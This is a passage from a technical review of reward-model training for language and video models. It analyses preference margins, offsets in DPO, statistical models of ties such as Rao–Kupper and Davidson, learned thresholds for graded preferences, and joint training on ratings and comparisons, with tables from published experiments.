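Rating points also need converting to the reward model's units. On the 100-point scale for compressed videos, one unit of quality corresponded to about 7 points, so using the raw difference between ratings of 80 and 60 would set a margin of 20 instead of about 3.

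### Llama 2 and Llama 3

The best-known test of a margin is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open language models. Annotators compared two answers and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which included "unsure"). Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for helpfulness and safety, and tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. For the four ratings in that order, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of test pairs each model ranked correctly.

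| Margins | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins helped most on the clearest pairs, where large margins added 1.6 points. On average, margins added about half a point. Meta gives no error bars, but it held out 1,000 test pairs from each of 14 batches of data. Even if all 14,000 were helpfulness pairs, each average would have a standard error of about 0.4 points. The models were tested on the same pairs, so the differences between them are more certain than that, but the gain is small either way. Meta's report also warns that large margins hurt performance on similar answers, based on a fall from 55.0% to 54.3% in one column.

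Meta dropped the margin from its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says the improvements diminished as the data grew. It reports no numbers for this, but the explanation is plausible, since a model with enough comparisons can learn the size of gaps from how often similar answers win. The labels may also have changed. While Meta was collecting data for Llama 2, the share of "negligibly better" labels grew as the chat models improved, and those pairs have a margin of 0.

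Another experiment in *Llama 2* suggests that the margin leaves out information that absolute labels provide. For the safety reward model, annotators also recorded whether each answer was safe, and Meta added a loss term for those labels. With this term, the model caught 90.4% of unsafe answers at a fixed cut-off, up from 73.0%, while its accuracy on pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%.

### An offset in direct preference optimisation

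Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put a margin into DPO, which treats $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ as the reward of an answer. With scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the winner and the loser, the new loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \alpha \log(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

the negative log-probability that the winner's noisy lead exceeds the offset. The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the offset, and 0 gives ordinary DPO.

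The experiment with human ratings used a seven-point scale for summaries of Reddit posts. A gap of 1 point gives an offset of $\log 1 = 0$, and a gap of 6 gives 1.79. Amini and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so for the largest gap the loss falls to 0.69, where ordinary DPO starts, only once training has multiplied the winner's odds against the loser by $e^{1.79/0.5} = 36$. An offset therefore pushes the language model further from its starting point. In a test on film reviews, higher values of $\alpha$ brought both higher rewards and more drift.

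GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those from ordinary DPO on 100 posts, at five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the average of 53.6% is only weak evidence of an improvement.

The results were stronger in two tasks where a classifier supplied the scores. Amini and colleagues trained many models and picked out those that no other model beat on both reward and drift. For film reviews, all of these models were trained with the offset when there were 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, and two thirds were when there were 7,500. For reducing toxicity, all of them were trained with the offset at 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, and 57% were at 10,000. With the smaller toxicity datasets, the offset version cut toxicity almost in half, while ordinary DPO barely changed it.

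The offset uses the logarithm of the score difference, so it is negative when the difference is below 1. This was true of many pairs in the film review data, where scores ran from 0 to 2. A difference of 0.1 gives an offset of −2.3, which lowers the initial gradient on that pair from 0.5 to 0.09. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from nearly ignoring close pairs, as a weight would, rather than from requiring larger reward gaps on clear ones.

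### Margins from AI scores

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared several sources of preference strength using UltraFeedback, whose scores and comparisons both come from AI ratings. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model by DPO, with six random seeds per method. They used the difference between two answers' scores as a margin or as a weight, and also tried a fixed margin of 1.

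The paper's own proposal replaces the scores with a comparison of two preferences. A labeller sees that A was preferred to B and C to D, and says which preference is stronger. If the preference for A over B is stronger, the margin for that pair is set to the difference between the model's current rewards for C and D.

| Method | Accuracy on test pairs | RewardBench | Wins against plain DPO | AlpacaEval |
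|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | 75.5 | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 75.8 | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The score margins clearly beat the fixed margin on RewardBench, a set of pairs with known winners, and in wins against plain DPO, so the size of the differences carried useful information. But the judge for those wins was a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and it may favour a model that fits UltraFeedback's scores closely. On AlpacaEval, a win rate against a reference model, here adjusted for length, the gain from score margins was 0.7 points, and each figure had an uncertainty of about 0.7.

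On RewardBench, score margins raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 75.7% to 80.4% but lowered it on difficult chat pairs from 64.5% to 63.3%. Like the Llama 2 results, this suggests that margins make reward models better at judging clear differences and somewhat worse at judging subtle ones.

Comparing preferences by strength did best on three of the four measures, but in this experiment Chittepu and colleagues computed the comparisons from the same scores. The result is therefore about how to use strength, and doesn't test their argument that annotators judge strength more reliably by comparing preferences than by giving numbers. In a smaller experiment, also without human labels, GPT-4.1-mini compared the preferences directly, and all methods trained on 5,000 pairs. The new method beat plain DPO 62.2% of the time, against 56.9% for score margins and 50.7% for weights. The order was different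 for accuracy on test pairs, where weights were highest at 64.0% and score margins (61.3%) were below plain DPO (62.8%).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* derives the strength of a preference from "good", "normal" and "bad" labels. One of its baselines multiplies the Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 3 or 10 depending on the labels of the two answers (the paper calls this number a margin). On a role-play test with 500 questions, this weighting raised the average of four measures from 63.5 to 64.2. When the training data also included general comparisons, it raised the average from 66.3 to 67.9. In the paper's own method, which keeps the absolute level of each label, using the labels raised the average on the mixed data from 68.1 to 70.2. This gain was slightly larger, but the two comparisons also had different baselines.

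None of these studies settles which form of loss is best. *Beyond Binary Preferences* compared margins, weights and soft labels by training three base models on each of two datasets of graded preferences. Across these six settings, weights had the highest average on RewardBench (76.8%, against 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels), but margins had the highest on RM-Bench (62.8%, against 62.0% for weights and 59.9% for soft labels). Each method came first in at least one setting on each benchmark. The main comparison doesn't include a plain Bradley–Terry model, so it can't show whether any of the three methods improves on one.

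### How margins inflate rewards

Suppose 88% of annotators prefer A to B. Without a margin, the loss is lowest when A's score is 2.0 higher than B's. If every label has a margin of 1, whichever answer it favours, the best gap is 2.9, and with a margin of 3 it is 4.9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, gaps of 2.9 and 4.9 imply that A wins 95% and 99% of the time, so a reward model that exactly minimises the loss with a margin is overconfident.

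This matters when a developer trains a language model against the scores. In KL-regularised training with $\beta = 1$, a lead of 2.0 multiplies the odds of producing A instead of B by about 7, and a lead of 4.9 multiplies them by about 130. Raising $\beta$ would correct for this if margins stretched every gap equally, but larger margins stretch gaps more. Best-of-N sampling is unaffected as long as the order of the scores stays the same.

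In Llama 2, margins stretched the reward scores into two clumps at the extremes, and larger margins made the split stronger. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such changes. The final reward models still tended to give higher scores to answers that people, rating each one individually, had placed higher on a seven-point scale, so the stretching had not destroyed the order of quality.

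A dangerous medical error may warrant a much larger gap than its win rate implies, as Whitfill and Slocum argue. But a margin is a poor way to set a particular gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows past the margin. Whitfill and Slocum's squared error penalises a gap that is too large as well as one that is too small.

Margins computed from the model's own scores can also create a feedback loop, in which larger leads produce larger margins, which push the leads up again. Chittepu and colleagues found that unlimited margins made their loss unstable and sometimes caused it to explode. They capped the margins, blocked training from changing them directly, and computed them with a slowly updated copy of the model.

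### Adapting to the reliability of the label

A large rating difference is partly luck. If the true gaps between answers are normally distributed around zero and the rating noise is independent, the best estimate of a gap is the observed difference multiplied by its reliability $R$. That suggests a margin of

$$m = a\,R\,(y_w - y_l), \qquad R = \frac{\text{variance of true gaps}}{\text{variance of true gaps} + \text{variance of noise}},$$

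where $a$ converts rating points into units of reward. Suppose true gaps have a variance of 2 and each rating has noise with a variance of 1. With one rating per answer, the difference has a noise variance of 2, so $R$ is 0.5 and an observed difference of 3 points justifies a margin of only 1.5 points. With three ratings per answer, $R$ is 0.75 and the margin is 2.25 points.

Other methods estimate the margin during training. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) adjusts it according to the reward model's confidence. *APLOT* (2025) traces adaptive margins to metric learning, where the required separation between examples depends on their similarity or difficulty. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) argues that a model trained without accounting for the distance between answers may overfit noisy data. Relying on the confidence of the model being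 trained is risky, because it can be highly confident and wrong about a whole class of answers.

Weights can also account for unreliable labels. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model to score the steps of an AI agent that searches for information. A step's training score depends on how much the step raises the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. The reward model learns from both these scores and comparisons between pairs of steps. The training weights each comparison in proportion to the gap between the two scores, because small gaps may be noise. For example, if each step had eight attempts and a true success rate of 50%, the difference between two success rates would have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so a lead of one attempt would mean very little. *AdaJudge* (2026) weights comparisons less steeply, by the square root of the preference's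 strength, so a strength of 3 counts 1.7 times as much as a strength of 1.

However, similar answers may already have too little influence. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that the size of a training update depends on the force multiplied by a factor that grows with the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. A correct program and a copy with one bug may have nearly the same representation, so the model learns little from the pair even when it ranks them in the wrong order. They weight each pair by the inverse of that distance and report gains of over 5% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Weighting by rating differences would instead reduce the influence of any close pair that also had similar ratings.

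Developers can avoid calibrating strength between raters by using only its order within one rater's labels. Kaufmann and colleagues sort each annotator's comparisons from strongest to weakest and train the model to reproduce that ranking, with an imaginary comparison with a lead of 0 in last place. For two comparisons with leads $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, of which the first is stronger, the probability of the ranking is

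$$\frac{e^{\Delta_1}}{e^{\Delta_1} + e^{\Delta_2} + 1} \times \frac{e^{\Delta_2}}{e^{\Delta_2} + 1}.$$

If both leads are 1, the loss raises the first with a gradient of size 0.58 and lowers the second with a gradient of size 0.15. Shifting or stretching a rater's scale has no effect, because neither changes the order of that rater's rating differences. In simulations that used response time to indicate strength of preference, and gave each group of comparisons a different overall speed, the method needed only 61–83% as much data to match a Bradley–Terry model. Real ratings would produce many ties, since a five-point scale allows only five sizes of difference.

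A stronger stated preference can also be less reliable. If five annotators all call A slightly better, the label is reliable but the gap is small. A label of "much better" from one hurried annotator is doubtful, though the gap may be large. A single number taken from the stated strength would be higher for the second pair. A developer with several labels per pair can instead set the margin from the average strength and the weight from the annotators' agreement.

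## Ties and degrees of preference

The margins and weights in the last section require a winner, but many comparisons don't have one. Llama 2's weakest label, "negligibly better", also covered "unsure", and HelpSteer2-Preference left out pairs whose labels averaged to zero. How a developer should handle such pairs depends on why neither answer won.

### What a tie can mean

A person may choose "tie" because they see how two answers differ and don't care, as when one answer about the sky mentions sunsets and the other mentions prisms. They may also choose it because one answer is better by too little to notice, such as one clumsy phrase in 400 words. A developer can tell these cases apart by asking people who chose "tie" to pick a side anyway. Their picks should split evenly if they are indifferent, but favor the better answer if they have a faint impression of the difference.

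Two answers may get equal ratings only because the scale has few levels. In the earlier table of rating probabilities, A leads B by 0.8, and T leads S by the same amount. If each answer gets one rating, A and B tie 28% of the time, while the excellent answers S and T tie 75% of the time because most of their ratings are 5s. In a direct comparison, the chance of a tie should depend on the lead, so it should be about the same for both pairs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, had the same annotators rate and compare videos, and report that people could still tell apart videos with equal ratings.

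A joint model therefore shouldn't turn equal ratings into tied comparisons, which would also count the ratings twice.

### The Rao–Kupper model

Rao and Kupper proposed a model of unnoticed differences in 1967. The annotator perceives the true lead $\Delta = q_A - q_B$ plus logistic noise $\varepsilon$, and names a winner only if the perceived lead is larger than a threshold $\zeta$ in one direction or the other. So A wins when $\Delta + \varepsilon > \zeta$, and B wins when $\Delta + \varepsilon < -\zeta$. Because the logistic distribution is symmetric,

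$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta), \qquad P(B \succ A) = \sigma(-\Delta - \zeta),$$

and a tie takes the remaining probability. With a lead of 1 and a threshold of 1, A wins $\sigma(0) = 50\%$ of the time, B wins $\sigma(-2) = 12\%$, and 38% of comparisons are ties. A threshold of 0 gives back the Bradley–Terry model. In terms of strengths, with $\nu = e^{\zeta}$, the chance that A wins is $p_A/(p_A + \nu p_B)$, as if A had to beat an opponent $\nu$ times as strong as B.

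Glenn and David had added the same kind of threshold to Thurstone's model in 1960, according to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026).

### Davidson's alternative

Davidson's model of 1970 has no perceptual threshold. Instead it treats the tie as a third option, whose strength is proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

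$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}{p_A + p_B + 2\nu\sqrt{p_A p_B}}.$$

Here $\nu$ is a different parameter, and $\nu = 0$ means no ties. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Davidson wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds of A against B always equal $p_A/p_B$. Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) extend the model to choices among more than two items in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*.

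The two models make different predictions about how many votes each answer would lose to a new "tie" button. Without the button, an answer A that leads B by 1 wins 73% of votes and B wins 27%. If the button then attracts 38% of votes, Davidson's model predicts that A and B each lose 38% of their votes, leaving them with 45% and 17%. Under Rao–Kupper, A loses 32% of its votes and B loses 56%, because raters who perceive the weaker answer as better usually perceive only a small lead. A developer could test which model is more accurate by showing the same pairs with and without the button.

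The two models also differ on pairs where one answer is much better than the other. In the table, equally good answers tie half the time under both models ($\nu = 3$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson, the settings that Chen, Yang and colleagues use).

| Lead of A | Rao–Kupper: A wins / tie / B wins | Davidson: A wins / tie / B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
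| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |
| 5 | 98% / 1.8% / 0.2% | 85% / 14% / 0.6% |

When two scores are far apart, a tie is therefore much less likely under Rao–Kupper than under Davidson's model. In training, the gradient from such a tie pulls the scores together with a magnitude of up to 1 under Rao–Kupper, but at most 0.5 under Davidson's model. If annotators press "tie" when they are bored, those labels will distort the scores less under Davidson's model.

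### Dropping, splitting and forbidding ties

Most developers don't model ties. For Llama 3, Meta trained its DPO stage only on pairs labelled "significantly better" or "better" and discarded pairs with similar answers. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes another common approach, which counts a tie as half a win for each side. *TasteRoute* (2026) does this for rankings of generated videos. Some analysts instead count a tie as a full win for each side.

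Suppose A's true lead is 1 and 38% of comparisons are ties. With a very large number of labels on this pair, each treatment would recover the following lead.

| Treatment | If ties follow Rao–Kupper | If ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Drop ties | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| Half a win each | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| A full win each | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Fit Rao–Kupper | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Fit Davidson | 1.43 | 1.00 |

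Dropping ties is harmless under Davidson's model because the odds among the remaining votes are still $p_A/p_B$. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping them exaggerates the stronger answer's lead because ties remove a larger share of the weaker answer's votes. Splitting ties understates the lead under both models. Fitting a tie model helps only if that model is approximately correct.

As with margins, adjusting $\beta$ can't undo the effect of splitting ties, because it isn't the same for every lead. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derive the lead that split ties produce when the Rao–Kupper model is true:

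$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\nu + (1+\nu^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-\Delta}}.$$

With $\nu = 5$, a lead of 1 shrinks by 42% to 0.58, while a lead of 5 shrinks by 19% to 4.06. The error never exceeds $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.96 here, so splitting ties distorts small leads proportionally more.

Liu, Ge and Zhu apply the same formula to forms that forbid ties, assuming that people without a clear preference choose at random. If people instead follow a preference too slight to pass the threshold, A wins whenever $\Delta + \varepsilon > 0$. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, and the fit recovers the true lead of 1. Forbidding ties is then the best treatment, but it is the worst if people fall back on an irrelevant rule, such as the instruction in HelpSteer2-Preference to prefer the shorter answer.

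How ties are handled hardly matters when there are few of them. In the Vienna survey of universities, 186 students preferred London to Paris, 91 preferred Paris and 26 were undecided. For this pair alone, London leads by 0.65 if the undecided students are split evenly or modelled with Rao–Kupper, and by 0.71 if they are dropped or modelled with Davidson.

The order of the items is also more reliable than the gaps between them. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that if judges compare every pair equally often, Davidson's model ranks the items in the same order as giving two points for a win and one for a tie. Preference data for reward models is nowhere near that balanced, though.

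*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) declared a tie when two algorithms' results were practically equivalent, and found that Davidson's model fitted clearly worse than the simpler treatments of dropping ties, splitting them or awarding two wins. The comparison may not be fair, because the fit scores describe different data. Davidson's model has to predict the ties, while the other treatments first remove them or turn them into wins.

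### Thresholds for "slightly better" and "much better"

A form with graded preferences needs more thresholds on the lead. Let a perceived lead between $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ mean "slightly better", one between $\zeta_2$ and $\zeta_3$ "better", and anything above $\zeta_3$ "much better". Then, for example,

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_2) - \sigma(\Delta - \zeta_3).$$

These thresholds divide the difference in quality between two answers into categories, unlike the rating thresholds $\tau_k$, which apply to the quality of a single answer. With thresholds of 1, 2 and 3, if A leads B by 1, annotators call A much better 12% of the time, better 15% and slightly better 23%. They call it a tie 38% of the time and prefer B the remaining 12%.

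The margin loss from the last section, $-\log\sigma(\Delta - m)$, fits neatly into this model. If the margin for "better" equals $\zeta_2$, then

$$\sigma(\Delta - \zeta_2) = P(\text{A is better}) + P(\text{A is much better}).$$

A margin loss is therefore the negative log-probability that A is *at least* this much better. This fully captures the label "much better", which has no upper bound, but it leaves out the upper bound on the gap for weaker labels. Suppose an annotator calls A slightly better and the model scores A 4 points above B. Under the full threshold model, that gap is too large, and the loss reduces it with a gradient of magnitude 0.83. The margin loss, with a margin of 1, still increases the gap slightly, with a gradient of magnitude 0.05.

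*Beyond Binary Preferences* criticises margin losses for having no underlying model of how people give graded labels. This is too strong, because each term is a proper probability, and Chen, Yang and colleagues had already pointed out that DPO with a fixed offset is the Rao–Kupper version of DPO without the ties. But the terms don't combine into a model of the labels, because "at least slightly better" includes "much better". At a lead of 1, the six overlapping probabilities add up to 107%, although the six labels they stand for together occur 62% of the time.

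The overlap leads to the inflation of rewards described in the last section. If we use the label frequencies above, drop the ties and set margins of 1, 2 and 3, the margin loss is lowest at a lead of 3.1, but the true lead is 1. Dropping the ties alone would raise the lead only to 1.4. The main cause of the inflation here is the missing upper bound.

### Learning the thresholds with the reward

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces hand-picked margins with thresholds learned along with the reward model. Labels run from −3 to 3, so six thresholds divide the difference between the two responses' rewards into seven ranges. The loss is the negative log-probability of the range that matches the annotator's label. With one threshold on each side of zero, this is the Rao–Kupper model. The 9,125 pairs from HelpSteer2 include those with no overall winner.

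As with rating thresholds, something has to stop the scores and thresholds from growing together without limit. The paper uses a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training. With $\lambda = 1$, they settled early. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they moved in sudden jumps, and the researchers excluded the checkpoints from those periods because the scores were too unreliable. The researchers still had to tune $\lambda$ by hand for each model and dataset, and its value partly determines the scale of the scores.

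The thresholds can be symmetric, so that "A much better" needs the same lead in score as "B much better", or all six can be fitted separately. The paper justifies fitting them separately by citing biases such as loss aversion. But swapping the two answers on the screen turns "much better" into "much worse", so if their order is random, only a preference for one position can make the thresholds asymmetric.

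The main experiment trained three base models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on two benchmarks, alongside that of the best of the three older losses (margin, weight and soft label) in each setting.

| Data and base model | RewardBench: best older loss | Symmetric | Free | RM-Bench: best older loss | Symmetric | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2 (margin) | 84.3 | 80.9 | 65.7 (margin) | 65.1 | 61.6 |
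| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 80.0 (weight) | 77.9 | 76.7 | 63.0 (weight) | 64.7 | 58.0 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 80.7 (soft label) | 76.8 | 77.7 | 62.7 (soft label) | 63.7 | 57.3 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 80.5 (soft label) | 80.7 | 76.5 | 67.3 (weight) | 67.6 | 66.6 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 75.6 (weight) | 74.9 | 70.4 | 62.0 (margin) | 60.1 | 60.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 73.0 (weight) | 76.4 | 68.5 | 60.9 (margin) | 61.5 | 56.3 |

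Symmetric thresholds beat all three older losses in 7 of the 12 comparisons. In the other 5, an older loss did better, by as much as 3.9 points. On average, symmetric thresholds did about as well as picking the best older loss in hindsight (78.5% against 78.3% on RewardBench, and 63.8% against 63.6% on RM-Bench). This is an advantage because a developer can't know beforehand which older loss will do best.

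The size of the advantage is hard to judge because each figure comes from a single random seed. Zephyr is a fine-tuned version of Mistral, yet the soft-label loss on HelpSteer2 scored 69.4% with one model and 80.7% with the other. Free thresholds did worse than symmetric ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. Unstable training may explain this better than overfitting, since three extra parameters should hardly cause overfitting in a model with billions.

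The paper also tests a loss that penalises the lead whenever it is on the wrong side of any threshold. This loss usually did worse than the symmetric version. However, the printed formula gives "slightly better" the same target range as a tie, and if the code does too, the experiments didn't test the loss fairly.

### Predicting the strength of a preference

On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the symmetric model predicted the exact label 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. On its training pairs, it did so 60.2% and 95.7% of the time. The researchers also took reward models trained with older losses and added thresholds after training, but the best of these came within one level on only 48.7% of test pairs.

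This is a weak baseline. In the dataset as a whole, about 22% of pairs have no overall preference and 33% a slight one, so always guessing "tie" would come within one level about 55% of the time. The baseline is probably weak because the researchers fitted the added thresholds on the same pairs that the reward models had trained on, where memorisation makes the leads larger than on new pairs. Fitting them on held-out pairs would have been a better test of whether thresholds and rewards need joint training.

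In a separate comparison with a plain Bradley–Terry model, symmetric thresholds reduced errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282. The average size of an error, measured by how much higher the wrong answer scored than the right one, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. This second drop may mostly reflect a difference in scale, because the penalty limits the scale of the symmetric model's scores and the plain model has no comparable limit.

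The researchers also moved labels one level up or down at random. With every training label moved, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. When only some labels were moved, the lowest accuracy was 80.8%. The researchers conclude that learned thresholds absorb systematic errors by annotators, but the errors in this test were random, with each label equally likely to move either way. The moves also could not reverse a winner, since "slightly better" became either "better" or a tie. Replacing labels with random ones lowered accuracy more, to 80.4% when a quarter were random and 75.7% when half were. Nobody has yet tested the more realistic case of annotators who each exaggerate by a different amount.

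### Training with explicit ties on text

Chen, Yang and colleagues added both tie models to DPO. For translation, they sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. They used the best and worst as a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries, the tied pairs were those that an earlier DPO model could barely separate.

Training ordinary DPO with the tied pairs labelled as wins for the slightly better text lowered quality. Training the Rao–Kupper and Davidson versions with the same pairs avoided this loss. They reached about the same quality as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, but the language model drifted less from its starting point. Modelling ties therefore reduced the drift needed to reach a given quality, but didn't raise the best quality that training could reach.

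The gain in telling ties from clear preferences was larger. The next table shows the leads on new translation pairs at $\beta = 0.1$.

| Training | Mean lead, clear pairs | Spread of leads, tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper, both | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson, both | 4.6 | 2.0 |

A model trained only on pairs with a clear preference gave near-ties very large reward margins in one direction or the other. Adding ties to ordinary DPO training shrank the margins for all pairs, while the tie models kept them large for clear pairs and small for near-ties.

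Liu, Ge and Zhu tested the Rao–Kupper model on a large public dataset of human comparisons that has no tie labels. They had two language models look for ties among more than 160,000 pairs, and one found 847 while the other found 3,553. Ties made up only 0.5% to 2% of the data, too few to affect training much, so the researchers discarded other pairs to raise the proportion of ties. The tie version of DPO then did better the more ties the data contained. Its advantage was largest when the data contained only ties, but most developers don't work with such data.

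They also tried correcting for ties in the original data by adding the bias formula to the loss. With a very small language model, accuracy on test pairs rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. All four accuracies they report are multiples of 1/240, which suggests a small test with a standard error of about 3 points. A larger model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 55.8% of decided comparisons according to one AI judge and 53.7% according to another.

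### Training with explicit ties on video

The largest set of human tie labels here comes from Liu, Liu and colleagues, whose annotators compared 182,000 pairs of generated videos on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt. They trained one reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss and another with the Rao–Kupper loss, fixing $\nu$ at 5 so that the predicted chance of a tie between equally good videos is two thirds. (Their printed formula applies $\nu$ to the wrong video, which would cap A's chance of winning at 20%.) The Bradley–Terry model gave the two videos in many tied pairs very different scores, while the Rao–Kupper model kept the score gap near zero for ties and large for clear wins. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a later video reward model with the same loss and the same $\nu$.

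Ties also make the accuracy figures harder to interpret. When ties count as a third outcome, the benchmark uses whichever cut-off between "tie" and "win" gives the highest accuracy. On motion, random scores reach 59.1%, presumably because the chosen cut-off makes almost every pair a tie, and the trained reward model reaches 66.0%. With ties left out, random scores reach 49.6% and the reward model reaches 74.7%.

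In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built ties from ratings instead. Annotators marked single videos as pass or fail. The researchers paired passes with fails, often from different prompts. They also paired passes with each other as ties, counting each tie as half a win for each video. They left out pairs of fails, arguing that two failed videos are often not equally bad.

Adding the ties raised the reward model's accuracy only from 77.6% to 78.3%, but it made a larger difference to a video generator trained against the reward model. The generator's score for the realism of people rose from 0.843 before training to 0.900 when the reward model had learned with ties, and to 0.869 when it had learned without them. Without the ties, the reward model spread its scores for passing videos more widely and gave the top-ranked videos larger advantages. Lian and colleagues suggest that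 these larger advantages lead a generator to exploit superficial features that happen to score well, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

These ties are equal ratings on a two-level scale, so many of the paired videos surely differed in quality. The ties seem to have helped by giving good videos similar rewards, rather than by describing people's preferences more accurately. That suits a developer who wants to remove visible faults, but not one who wants the generator to keep improving once its videos are acceptable, because the loss penalises the reward model for scoring an excellent video above an acceptable one.

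## Training one neural network on both labels

SoliReward turned its ratings into ties so that a single comparison loss could use them. A developer can also keep ratings and comparisons in their original forms and train one network on both.

### One score and a sum of two losses

The plainest design gives the network a single score and adds the squared error on ratings to the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons. With $N_r$ ratings and $N_c$ comparisons, and $\Delta$ for the winner's lead, the sum is

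$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} -\log\sigma(\Delta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{N_r}\sum_{\text{ratings}} \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s_y\big)^2.$$

The weight $\lambda$ may look like a matter of taste, but the joint likelihood implies a value for it. If a rating equals the score plus normal noise with variance $v$, it adds $(r_\theta - s_y)^2/2v$ to the negative log-likelihood, while a comparison adds its ordinary loss. Dividing the total by $N_c$ gives the sum above, with

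$$\lambda = \frac{N_r}{2\,v\,N_c}.$$

| Data | Weight $\lambda$ |
|---|---|
| 20,000 ratings with noise variance 1, and 40,000 comparisons | 0.25 |
| The same ratings and 80,000 comparisons | 0.125 |
| As in the first row, but each rating is the mean of three independent ones | 0.75 |
| As in the first row, but with the ratings recoded from 0–4 to 0–100 | 0.0004 |

In the first case, leaving $\lambda$ at 1 counts every rating four times. The value in the last row is so small because recoding multiplies each error by 25, and therefore each squared error by 625.

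Recoding also shows that the two losses use different units. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning in the comparison loss but one rating point in the squared error, and on a scale from 0 to 100 it can't mean both. The network can instead predict the rating as $k\,r_\theta(x,y) + m$ and learn $k$ and $m$. This formula is the inverse of the linear conversion from the continuous Thurstone model. The threshold loss for rating categories avoids $\lambda$ because both of its terms are already log-probabilities.

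Even with a well-chosen weight, training can start badly. If an untrained network scores every answer near 0, a rating of 3 produces a gradient of size 6 before weighting, against 0.5 for a comparison. Early training then mostly teaches the network the general level of the ratings.

$\lambda$ mainly affects the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, because the two losses can be minimized at different gaps. It has much less effect on the overall level of each prompt's scores, because only the ratings contain information about that level.

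### Two outputs on a shared network

Giving each loss its own output removes the units conflict. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, put two linear layers on top of one language model. The first outputs a single score and learns from comparisons. The second predicts a rating for each of several attributes, such as helpfulness and verbosity, and learns from ratings by squared error. The total loss is the unweighted sum of the two average losses. The two datasets need not contain the same answers.

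This design assumes only that the same internal features help predict both labels, not that one latent quality produces both. As a result, the ratings no longer fix the comparison output's constant $c(x)$, so a developer who needs an absolute level has to take it from the rating output.

Zhang and colleagues compared joint training with training each output alone. The table shows the percentage of test pairs that the rating output ranked correctly, using the mean of its predicted attributes as the score.

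| Base model and data | RewardBench, alone | RewardBench, joint | RM-Bench, alone | RM-Bench, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 comparisons and UltraFeedback | 50.6 | 63.6 | 50.2 | 55.1 |
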